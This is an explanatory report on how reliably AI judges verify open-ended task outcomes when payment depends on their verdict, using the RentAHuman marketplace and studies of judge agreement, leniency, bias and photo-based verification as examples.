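# Using AI judges to verify open-ended task outcomes: reliability, gaming and failure modes of automated graders

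## What does an AI judge do when payment depends on its verdict?

An AI judge is a model that reads a requirement and evidence, then returns a verdict or score on whether someone has met the requirement. Companies and researchers use AI judges to grade written answers, check whether a software agent finished its task, and review photos of physical work. Sometimes a payment depends on the verdict. In these cases, a claimant, which can be a person, a company or a program, reports that a task is done and gains if the verdict is favorable. The evidence is whatever the claimant or a device submits to support the report, such as a photo, a written report, a log or a sensor reading. The ground truth is what actually happened, as a check independent of the judge would establish it.

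On RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, AI agents (programs that plan and act with little supervision) can hire people for physical errands. RentAHuman's developer manual includes a sample job in which ten people hold promotional signs in Times Square for two hours, at $75 each. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, a report from the site's launch, describes a similar real offer, in which an agent offered $100 to anyone who would hold up a sign in a crowded spot. Suppose one of the ten people in Times Square uploads a photo of themselves with the sign. The platform holds the hirer's $75 in escrow until the hirer approves the work.

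### From event to payment

Five steps lie between the worker's two hours and the $75, and each can go wrong on its own: the event, the capture of evidence, the submission, the verdict and the payment.

First, the worker may stay for two hours, stay for twenty minutes, or never turn up. The instruction can also be ambiguous. For example, the sample job adds "bright clothing preferred", which leaves it unclear whether a worker in a grey coat has met the terms.

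Capture turns the event into a record. A photo shows one instant from one angle, so even a photo taken honestly leaves out nearly all of the two hours. A phone's clock or location reading may be wrong, and a worker who wants to cheat can pose. Some hirers try to tie the photo to a place. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 job postings from RentAHuman's public listing and found a $10 job for glacier photos that required workers to keep the GPS tags and other data that a camera writes into the file.

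A worker can submit the wrong picture, an old one or somebody else's. Shrinking a file before upload can also remove detail the judge needs. In a sample dispute in RentAHuman's manual, a hirer complains that product photos were 800 by 800 pixels when the job had asked for at least 3,000 by 3,000.

The AI judge is used only at the verdict, when it has a file and a written requirement to work from. It cannot see the event itself, and it may misread the sign or mistake another square for Times Square. *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* (Wilkins) illustrates this limit with a WIRED reporter's trial of the platform. The reporter, Reece Rogers, took a $110 job delivering flowers to the AI company Anthropic, discovered that it was a marketing stunt, and stopped replying. By the next day the agent had sent ten messages asking about the delivery, some only half an hour apart, but without an answer from Rogers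 it had nothing to judge.

Workers can do a job properly and still not be paid. Mehta and Deshkumar report that one of them applied for a job that consisted of following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application, and no money came. They suspect that some hirers collect the work at the application stage, before they owe anything, though a single attempt cannot show how common this is. The platform's timer can produce the opposite error, because it can trigger payment before anybody has reached a verdict. In one of RentAHuman's sample jobs, the deadline is 1 April, and if the hirer does nothing, the money goes to the worker on 3 April. The hirer can prevent this by opening a dispute, which freezes the escrow until an administrator reviews the case.

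An error made earlier in the process can also lead to a wrong payment, even when the judge makes no mistake. For example, a judge can read every detail of the Times Square photo correctly and still release $75 for twenty minutes of work.

### Who gives the verdict on RentAHuman

RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, tells the hirer to state what proof they need, review it against the task, approve the work and then release the escrow. The hirer may be a person, so an AI does not make every decision. The hirer may also be an AI agent, because RentAHuman lets agents register with a name and an email address and no human operator, and its tools prompt them to confirm delivery or release payment.

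Press accounts go further. Becher (2026) writes in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* that the agent reviews the worker's photo and that its confirmation automatically triggers the payment. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (July 2026), a lawyer also writes that payment is released automatically once a task is marked complete. But neither account follows an actual payment from photo to payout, and the lawyer could not have taken a job because the platform offers none in Iran, where the lawyer signed up.

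The postings themselves are better evidence, up to a point. Of the 303 that Mehta and Deshkumar collected, 99 came through channels built for software, but a person can post a job through a programming interface and still open every photo. Seven of the postings are more suggestive because they asked workers to phone an organisation and send structured answers to an address on the hirer's own system. Mehta and Deshkumar infer that a program took in these results with no human review, but it may have stored the answers without judging them.

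So the approver may be a person, an agent or a timer, and the share of each is unknown. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but Becher reported in March 2026 that a co-founder put the number of finished jobs at about 5,500. Artificial Studio (2026), a software vendor's blog, relays an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit* that disputed the claim that bots are hiring people at scale.

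Two competitors nominally keep a person in the loop. Glama's *Human Pages*, a directory entry for one of them, lists an approval tool with an instruction for the agent to confirm with its user before approving. GetterDone requires the user's confirmation for every paid action. How much protection this gives depends on whether the user opens the photo or just types "yes".

In some prototypes, an AI judge's verdict releases payment automatically. In GroundTruth, a hackathon project, a model checks the worker's photo or form, and the system then pays without further approval. If the model cannot reach a clear result, the system withholds payment and sends the task to review. The developers mention adversarial testing but give no error rates. Chainlink, which runs infrastructure for blockchain applications, lists a similar project called Agent Labor, in which the workers are themselves AI agents.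 Several computers each use a language model to check whether the submission meets the job's requirements, and the worker can collect the money if their results agree. This protects against one faulty computer, but much less against a mistake that all the models make.

### Why anyone would use a judge

Some requirements need no judge. Another of RentAHuman's sample jobs asks for ten photos of each product, as PNG files, at least 3,000 pixels on each side, on a white background. A few lines of code can count the files and check their format and size. The background is harder to check, because the hirer in the sample dispute objects to "distracting backgrounds" and there is no formula for what counts as distracting. An outcome is open-ended when many different results would satisfy the requirement and there is no exact answer to compare them with. For example, ten honest workers in Times Square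 would send ten different photos that all meet the requirement.

People can judge such things, but their time is expensive relative to the jobs. The median price in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample was $25 per worker, more than a third of the jobs paid under $10, and some social-media jobs offered 500 places at $1 each. If a reviewer costs $20 an hour and spends three minutes on each claim (both figures are illustrative), review costs $1 per claim, as much as the cheapest jobs pay, and 500 claims take 25 hours. The platform could not do much of this reviewing itself, because it has a team of three, according to *RentAHuman*, the start-up investor Y Combinator's profile of the company. For a $200 photo shoot, a few minutes of the hirer's attention costs little relative to the payment it protects. The economic case for an AI judge is therefore strongest when there are many small claims.

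### Adequate, authentic, done

"Check the photo" can mean three things. The judge may be asked to assess adequacy, which is whether the evidence, taken at face value, shows what the requirement calls for. It may be asked to assess authenticity, which is whether the photo is unaltered and was taken by this worker at this place on this day. Or it may be asked to assess completion, which is whether the worker did the job, and this is what the hirer cares about.

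Whether the work was done, whether the photo is authentic and whether it is adequate evidence are separate questions. A worker who poses for a minute and goes home can send an adequate, authentic photo of work that never happened. Someone who stood there for the full two hours, forgot to take a picture and generated one that evening has done the job but submitted a fake. A blurred photo may be authentic, and the work complete, but the evidence is still inadequate. Insurers and retailers that pay out on customers' photos need to separate the same three questions.

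GroundTruth divides its check in roughly this way. It tests adequacy by checking whether the proof matches the requested task. It tests part of authenticity with a freshness challenge, set separately for each task, to catch reused photos. The project also lists task completion as a check, but a model that has only the photo must infer completion from what the photo shows. A fresh photo of a worker who then leaves without finishing the task would pass.

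That inference assumes something the image can't show, that people seldom produce a photo like this one without doing the work. The assumption is safer for some jobs than for others. JURIST mentions a task of checking whether a shop's address really exists, and an authentic photo of the shopfront with its street number is nearly all of that work. When the job is to hold a sign for two hours, the photo shows only a fraction of a second of it.

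### Counting the errors

A verdict can be wrong by accepting a false claim or by rejecting a true one. The table shows an invented batch of 100 claims, of which 90 are true.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 81 correct acceptances | 9 false rejections | 90 |
| Claim is false | 2 false acceptances | 8 correct rejections | 10 |

Sensitivity is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, here 81 of 90, or 90%. The other 10% is the false rejection rate, which covers workers who did the job but don't get paid. Specificity is the share of false claims that the judge rejects, here 8 of 10, or 80%, which leaves a false acceptance rate of 20%. The base rate is the share of all submitted claims that are false, 10% in this batch. Sensitivity and specificity are usually the other way round in fraud detection, because the "positive" case there is a fraud,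 whereas here it is a true claim.

The false acceptance rate is also easy to confuse with the share of payments that go to false claims. This judge accepts 20% of the false claims, but only 2 of the 83 claims it pays are false, about 2.4%. If a larger share of the batch were false, the 2.4% would rise even if the judge's error rates stayed the same, so the error rates alone are not enough to calculate the cost of errors.

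The percentage of verdicts that are right can be misleading as the only measure of a judge. The judge in the table scores 89%. A judge that accepted all 100 claims without looking at them would score 90%, because 90 of the claims are true, but its false acceptance rate would be 100%.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It compares two raters, or a judge and the ground truth, and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

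kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two raters' shares of "accept" plus the product of their shares of "reject". Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. For the judge that accepts everything, chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0 / 0.1 = 0. The judge in the table accepts 83 claims and rejects 17, so its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.764 and its kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53.

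Kappa can also mislead because it changes with the base rate. If half of the 100 claims were false and the judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity, raw agreement would fall to 85% while kappa would rise to 0.70. Kappa also doesn't distinguish false acceptances, which cost the hirer, from false rejections, which cost the worker. Anyone deciding whether to let a judge release money needs both error rates as well as kappa.

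Researchers often compare an AI judge with a human reviewer because human verdicts are much easier to collect than the ground truth. But if the reviewer sees only the same photo as the judge, the two can agree on every claim and both be wrong about the worker who left Times Square after twenty minutes. Detecting the error would require a witness on the corner or a record of the full two hours.

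## How closely do AI judges agree with people on written work?

Researchers have compared AI judges with people mostly on text, usually by asking both to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The best-known early result comes from MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a set of open-ended questions with human verdicts on pairs of answers. Strong judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks, according to the summary in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) notes that a GPT-4 judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other on writing and role-play, but less well on maths and reasoning.

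### Why 85% agreement can mean a kappa of 0.48

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Reliability without Validity*. They ran 21 models from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. One protocol compared each judge's verdict with the human label. Another repeated the same questions three to five times to see whether the verdict stayed the same. To check for bias, they also showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders and recorded the answers' lengths.

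On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of pairs. Kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51. A judge with 85% agreement typically had a kappa near 0.48.

Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie), so two raters guessing evenly would agree a third of the time. But correcting 85% for chance gives (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, still far above 0.48. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The 85% leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement over all pairs. On this reading, the judges agreed well with people only when people saw a clear winner. A platform that took 85% as its success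 rate would ignore the close calls, which are the cases most likely to end in a dispute.

The same judges' kappas varied much more on JudgeBench, whose 350 items are labelled for correctness rather than human preference. They ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place on MT-Bench to twentieth. A likely reason is that a judge can often guess which answer people will like without being able to solve the problem, but can't reliably pick the correct answer that way. Progress between models is also harder to see on MT-Bench. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.46 on MT-Bench and from 0.31 to 0.61 on JudgeBench. Most judges did better on RewardBench, the remaining benchmark, where they had to tell a chosen answer from a rejected one.

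| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Agreement with itself, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.932 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
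| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

These figures are from March and April 2026, and newer models have come out since. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the step-by-step reasoning of several models to keep the comparison even, so those models might do better in normal use. All the material was English text.

### Position, length and layout

Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts across repeated runs, scoring 0.992 for self-agreement, where 1 is perfect. But swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Running the same judge again can't show that its verdict is right, because a judge that always picked the first answer would also give the same verdict every time and would be useless.

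Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the pair, varied widely between models, even those from the same provider. On a measure where 0 means that order makes no difference overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125. This bias matters when a client asks a judge to choose the best of several submissions, but it can't arise when the judge sees only one claim at a time.

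Length has become less of a problem. Norman and colleagues cite research from around 2023 in which length explained 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts. In their test, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But they used only one set of instructions, and they warn that length could still matter under others.

AI judges may still favour a tidy structure. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compared documents from a pipeline that lays out its reasoning explicitly with documents from a single prompt, in machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. Claude Opus 4.6 judges preferred the pipeline's documents by margins of 15.6% to 32.0%, and judges from two other model families leaned the same way. Of four human experts who didn't know which documents were which, two preferred the plainer ones, one preferred the structured ones,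 and one saw no real difference. Four people are too few to settle who was right, but the judges' shared preference was clearly not a consensus among the experts.

### Leniency

A payment system has to decide whether a single submission is good enough, which is somewhat different from choosing between two answers. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), mainly at the National University of Singapore, tested AI judges on this kind of decision in *Beyond Consensus*. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge every comment as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, nearly 6,000 comments. About 7.5% were invalid, because they suggested something wrong or referred to code that didn't exist.

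Most of the 14 judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by every judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest and caught 53.5% of the invalid comments, but it also rejected about 16% of the valid ones.

Average agreement almost entirely hides a judge's failure to catch invalid comments. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones is right about 91% of the time on this material. It would be right slightly more often if it accepted every comment without reading it.

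When a judge's verdict decides payment, its false acceptance rate matters more than its overall accuracy, because workers choose whether to send a false claim. The judge is right 91% of the time overall, but if it accepted 75% of false claims, a worker who skipped the two hours in Times Square and claimed the $75 anyway would receive about $56 on average. The platform might not hear about the problem, since such a judge rarely rejects honest workers and they would have little to complain about.

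Jain and colleagues tried several remedies. They scored each by its largest error, across the six models with human labels, in estimating what share of a model's feedback was valid. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of the 14 judges only reduced this to 14.8 points, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or in a form the software couldn't match to a comment. Repairing most of those verdicts reduced the error to 4.8 points. A payment system would face the same problem and would need a rule for claims on which the judge returns no usable verdict.

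A "minority veto", which rejects a comment if any four of the 14 judges object, did better than the majority vote. Its largest error was 2.8 points. It accepted 95.5% of valid comments but caught only 30.9% of invalid ones, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to set the threshold at four objections.

The paper's most accurate method used human labels to estimate each judge's error rates, then corrected the overall share of valid feedback. With labelled feedback from five models, the largest error on the remaining model was 1.2 points. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, worse than with a plain majority vote. The method corrects only the overall share, so a platform could learn that 7% of last month's claims were false without learning which workers it should not have paid.

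Having several AI judges vote helps only to a limited extent, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the combined verdict of three language models repeated 73 of the 84 errors that another judge had made with confidence. Panels help when the errors are more random. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging the ratings of three different models brought them more than a third closer to human ratings of sentiment and toxicity.

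### Does the leniency carry over to other reports?

Other studies have also found that AI judges give higher scores than people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked written answers to a Polish legal exam. Although it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it consistently gave higher scores than the human examiners and missed many of the legal weaknesses they had listed. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) found a smaller gap on 30 AI-written research reports, which a judge scored at 4.48 out of 5 on average and human raters at 4.04. If payment required a score of 4.25, the average report would qualify under the judge's score but not under the human raters'.

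The Singapore figure of 25% doesn't apply to every judge and task. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in clinical records, and its figures imply that the best judge caught roughly 84% of them and raised a false alarm on about 2.5% of sound records. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, though, and the Singapore models are older, with none later than 2025.

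A judge's accuracy probably depends heavily on what it can check the work against. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten newer models the correct answers to 600 hard exam questions, the models marked responses with 96.5% accuracy on average. A report on an open-ended job has no such answer key. It may also be false because of what it leaves out, as when a cleaner lists the six rooms they cleaned but not the two they skipped. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that judges had particular difficulty counting several omissions in one report.

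So it is reasonable to assume that an AI judge will be lenient on a new kind of report, but not that its false acceptance rate will be 75%. Anyone who needs the actual rate has to measure it on their own claims.

### How scales and wording change the verdict

A system that pays for work scoring above a threshold also needs a scoring scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and 12 graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when both groups give identical scores and falls if one group is consistently more generous. This makes it a better guide for a pass mark than an ordinary correlation, which ignores a constant difference.

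Agreement between the average model score and the average human score was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.84 on 0–100 and 0.81 on 0–10. Agreement varied much more by type of task than by scale. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.91 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but 0.58 for summaries and 0.52 for MT-Bench's open-ended answers. The 0–10 scale did better on MT-Bench, so 0–5 isn't always the best choice. Each task had only 25 items, so small differences between scales are weak evidence that one is better.

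A judge's instructions can change which kinds of errors it makes while leaving the number of errors nearly the same. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam test, 81.3% of errors were false acceptances with minimal instructions, compared with 52.4% with detailed instructions and examples, and accuracy hardly changed. At the average error rate, a judge makes about 21 mistakes on the 600 answers. Minimal instructions would produce about 17 false acceptances and 4 false rejections, and detailed ones about 11 and 10. With the detailed instructions, the hirer would lose less to bad work, but more honest workers would go unpaid.

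Rewording an instruction can change a judge's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items and measured each judge's agreement with itself when the instruction was reworded and when it was repeated verbatim. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but by enough to matter in practice on only two. In a small test of ten questions and two judges, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a new wording reversed the preferred answer in 5 of 20 cases.

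These reversals can cancel out in an average. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under different instructions. One version asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. The share of prompts whose outcome changed was 28.2 percentage points higher with this version than when unchanged instructions were rerun, but the overall score fell by only 4.09 points. A researcher comparing two models might accept that, but a worker whose $75 depends on one verdict might not, even if the platform's overall pass rate hardly changes.

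*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric, the written list of criteria, without using human labels increased AI judges' agreement with each other but not with people.

Researchers can also test a judge by altering the submission itself. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, describes software that makes altered copies of a submission and checks whether the judge gives the expected verdict. Some changes, such as extra blank lines or a paraphrase, should not affect the verdict, while others deliberately turn a good answer into a bad one, or the reverse, and should change it.

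When a text was rewritten so that the right verdict changed, the four judges tested often failed to change theirs. They gave the correct verdict on an average of 63% of such rewrites in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful content, and 50% in FORTRESS, which covers risks to national security and public safety. On edited logs from software agents, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 inserted violations and the other three caught 14 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro made more of the opposite error, wrongly flagging 4 of 16 logs that met the criteria. Price was a poor guide to quality, since Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the four, had the best average on both HarmBench and FORTRESS.

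Dev and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that changes in layout affect judges more than changes in wording. On HarmBench, the judges averaged 50% to 62% on the layout tests and 72% on paraphrases, but on FORTRESS they did better on layout (73% to 83%) than on paraphrases (58%). The judges gave unaltered copies of student essays the expected score, on a scale of 1 to 6, only 37.5% of the time, so their poor results on reformatted essays can't be attributed to the formatting. Most tests had only 10 to 16 items, so the method is more useful than the percentages.

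### When the experts disagree too

AI judges are also harder to assess on specialist reports, because the people who set the standard often disagree. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and several AI judges marked model answers to 101 tasks against detailed rubrics. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each agreed with the experts at about 0.60, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.54. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.80 between people on a different task, which was evidently clearer. A kappa of 0.60 would be a poor result for a judge on that task, but on PRBench it matches the agreement between experts.

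A much smaller test on research reports had a similar result. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written reports. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. With only ten pairs, the margin of error on the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the test doesn't show that the judge agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other.

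An AI judge can agree with experts as much as they agree with each other and still be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians judged the same 50 AI responses and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47. All four AI judges approved more responses than the stricter clinician did. Whether they were too lenient depends on which clinician was right, and measuring agreement can't settle that. Whoever pays for reports has to decide whose standard applies before testing the judge against it.

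The agreement rate can also change a lot depending on which human standard the judge is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which judges and experts agreed between 66% and 96% of the time. In one of these studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. When experts are split, almost any verdict will match at least one of them. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, therefore recommend grouping items by how much the human raters agree. Within each group, they compare the judge with a human rater held out from the panel.

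AI judges can also get details wrong in specialist reports. Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues compared judges with human experts on oil-drilling reports in *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*. Smaller judges failed to keep track of numbers and technical terms even with a structured prompt. Breaking the assessment into separate criteria could make the results worse, because errors on each criterion carried over into the final score.

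### Checks before a judge goes into use

Norman and colleagues propose five minimum checks:

1. Report kappa or a similar measure alongside raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and measure position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times, with the model's randomness setting at zero and no stored answers.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
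5. If the judge agrees with itself above 0.95, confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

These checks were designed for judges that compare two answers. For a judge that sees one claim at a time, changing the claim's layout or wording is a better test than swapping positions. Counting how many individual verdicts change between runs is also useful, since Yorke's results show that a steady pass rate can hide many reversals.

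More importantly, none of the five checks separates false acceptances from false rejections. Kappa would at least show a problem with a judge like those in Singapore, since 91% agreement on that material corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.24. But to measure the two error rates, the buyer needs claims that an independent check has already shown to be true or false.

The test set also needs many false claims. If a random sample of 100 claims includes 8 false ones and a judge rejects all 8, its true rate of accepting false claims could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. If the judge rejected all 100 in a set of 100 false claims, that upper limit would fall to about 3% for claims like those in the test.

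## Can an AI judge tell from a photo that physical work was done?

A model has to read the scene in a photo correctly before it can judge whether the photo meets the requirement. *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly. It gave 26 vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, 1,378 pictures like those that solar installers and car repair shops take to document their work.

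Perrault and colleagues rendered the pictures from eleven scenes they built in the 3D graphics program Blender, seven from rooftop solar installation and four from vehicle repair. Each scene has a simulated phone camera, which focuses on the wrong spot in 15% of the frames and shakes in another 15%. Real photos would have been hard to use, because companies keep most of them private and may have only one label for a job with thousands of photos. In a rendered scene, the researchers can look up the exact angle of a tape measure or check whether a bolt is there.

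A model had to decide whether each picture met a written requirement and read facts from the picture, such as a serial number. Meeting the requirement shows that the photo is adequate, not that the work was completed. For example, a sharp close-up of a wire lying on the shingles is an adequate photo even though it shows bad work.

### Who decides what counts as adequate?

Perrault and colleagues wrote a scorer, a program that accepts a photo only if it meets every condition on a list. For example, in a close-up of the card that names a house's electrical circuits, each row of text must be at least 11 pixels high and the camera must be no more than 45 degrees from head-on.

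To set these thresholds, six people (four of the authors and two colleagues) judged about 30 pictures per scene against the same written requirement that the models were given. The researchers adjusted the scorer on 60% of these pictures and kept the rest for a final check. The scorer agreed with the group about as often as a single person did. On the 95 held-out pictures with a clear majority among the raters, it agreed with that majority 82% of the time. Five of the six raters agreed with the majority of the others between 76% and 92% of the time, and the sixth, who judged only two scenes, did so 67% of the time.

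Pairs of human raters gave the same verdict 98% of the time on photos of a board with a repair order written on it, but 64% of the time on photos of car damage. Krippendorff's alpha for the damage photos, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for more than two raters, was only 0.19. The damage requirement asked for a photo from "about an arm's length", and people differ on how far that is.

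The researchers left 43 pictures unscored because the verdict depended on such vague wording. They also dropped the adequacy question for number plates, where the raters split over plates that were small but legible. These exclusions are fair to the models, but they remove some of the photos a worker and a hirer would be most likely to dispute.

### About as good as one person

Perrault and colleagues scored adequacy verdicts with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted pictures that are adequate, and recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of adequate pictures that the judge accepts.

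F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.68, for an F1 of 0.61. One human rater who had not helped design the scorer reached an F1 of 0.59, with an error range of 0.50 to 0.67. Accepting every picture would give an F1 of about 0.33, because about a fifth of the randomly framed pictures were adequate.

| Judge | F1 | Inadequate pictures accepted | Adequate pictures rejected | Facts read correctly | Cost of all 1,378 pictures |
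|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.61 | 12% | 32% | 83% | $30.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.58 | 14% | 33% | 83% | $16.36 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.57 | 14% | 32% | 75% | $1.30 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.55 | 23% | 22% | 82% | $38.19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.54 | 11% | 38% | 84% | $7.16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.43 | 9% | 59% | 62% | $0.69 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 0.43 | 40% | 21% | 68% | not priced |

Matching a person is a weak standard here because the AI judge was compared with one non-expert who spent about ten seconds on each picture while doing other work. Single raters also often disagreed with the group.

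Most of these judges err towards rejecting adequate work, unlike the lenient judges of written work. GPT-6 Astra rejected 32% of the adequate photos and accepted 12% of the inadequate ones. At those rates, if 90 out of 100 photos were adequate, the judge would accept about 61 adequate photos and one inadequate one, and it would reject 29 workers who had sent what the hirer asked for. Perrault and colleagues warn that companies could use such systems to automate the rejection of legitimate work.

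The 12% false-acceptance rate may be too high, because the scorer is stricter than people are. In the held-out check, the human majority accepted 13 (18%) of the 71 pictures that the scorer rejected. Most people might therefore also accept some of the pictures counted as false acceptances by GPT-6 Astra. The 32% is harder to explain this way, because the human majority agreed with the scorer on 20 of the 24 pictures it accepted.

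The average also hides large differences between jobs. GPT-6 Astra accepted none of the inadequate photos of circuit cards but 41% of the inadequate photos of an angle gauge on a solar panel. Testing a judge on one kind of photo would therefore reveal little about how it performs on the other.

The cost argument for an AI judge is weaker than the three-minute review in the earlier example suggested. At 3 to 12 seconds per picture and $10 to $36 an hour, one person could check the whole set for $11 to $165, or roughly 1 to 12 cents a picture. GPT-6 Astra falls within that range at about 2 cents a picture. The savings come from cheaper models such as GLM-5.3 Flash, which costs about a tenth of a cent a picture and has an F1 too close to GPT-6 Astra's for the test to separate them.

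### Good at text, poor at tape measures

The facts the models read from the pictures help explain their verdicts. Perrault and colleagues scored how accurately the models read 24 kinds of fact from adequate pictures. Ten were text or digits, and on eight of those the average model was right at least 90% of the time. Long or unusual strings were harder. The average model read a car's 17-character identification number correctly 59% of the time, though Gemini 3.8 Flash read it correctly 89% of the time.

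The models did much worse on small parts and spatial relations. On average, they were right 67% of the time about whether the bolt that holds a solar mount to the roof was present, 57% about whether a wire touched the roof, and 55% about whether a tape measure was leaning. Random guessing would be right half the time on these yes-or-no questions.

Reading the tape itself was hardest. The average model came within an eighth of an inch of the right number 11% of the time, and the two best models did so 36% of the time. The use of rendered images probably doesn't explain the low scores. When an author photographed a real tape against benches, tables, a fence and other everyday objects, the best model read 44% of the measurements to the same precision, and most did far worse.

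Models that were better at spatial judgments and measurements also tended to give better adequacy verdicts, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for each skill. Skill at reading text had no detectable relation to verdict quality. So a judge's flawless reading of a serial number is little evidence that it can tell whether the equipment is properly installed.

### One tape measure, from requirement to rejection

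To show how far a solar panel stands above the roof, an installer must photograph a tape measure hooked at the roof surface and extended up to the panel's frame, with a legible number where the frame crosses it. The tape must be at right angles to the roof, because a leaning tape overstates the gap. The reading is the true gap divided by the cosine of the lean, so a 5-inch gap reads as about 5.3 inches when the tape leans by 20 degrees.

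Suppose the installer does this properly. In this invented example, the tape is one degree off a right angle, the photo is sharp, and the phone is 50 centimetres away. The photo would pass the scorer, which allows up to 5 degrees of lean and 65 centimetres of distance. The installer is crouching on a slope and holds the phone slightly crooked, so the tape looks slanted in the picture.

The judge now has to return a verdict, the number on the tape, an estimate of the true gap, and whether the tape is leaning. To judge the lean correctly, it has to compare the tape with the roof or the panel, but the models seem to compare it with the edges of the picture. They said upright tapes were leaning 75% of the time, and 23 of the 26 models did so more often as the camera rolled to one side.

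In this example, the judge mistakenly reports that the tape leans. It then correctly applies the requirement that the tape be at right angles to the roof, and rejects the photo. When models reported a lean in an adequate photo, they rejected the photo 99.6% of the time. Overall, the models rejected 77% of the adequate tape photos.

The installer may retake the photo from closer up to make the number easier to read. That would probably make things worse, because the models made this mistake most often in close shots that showed little of the roof. Even if the judge accepted the second photo, it would probably still record the wrong number.

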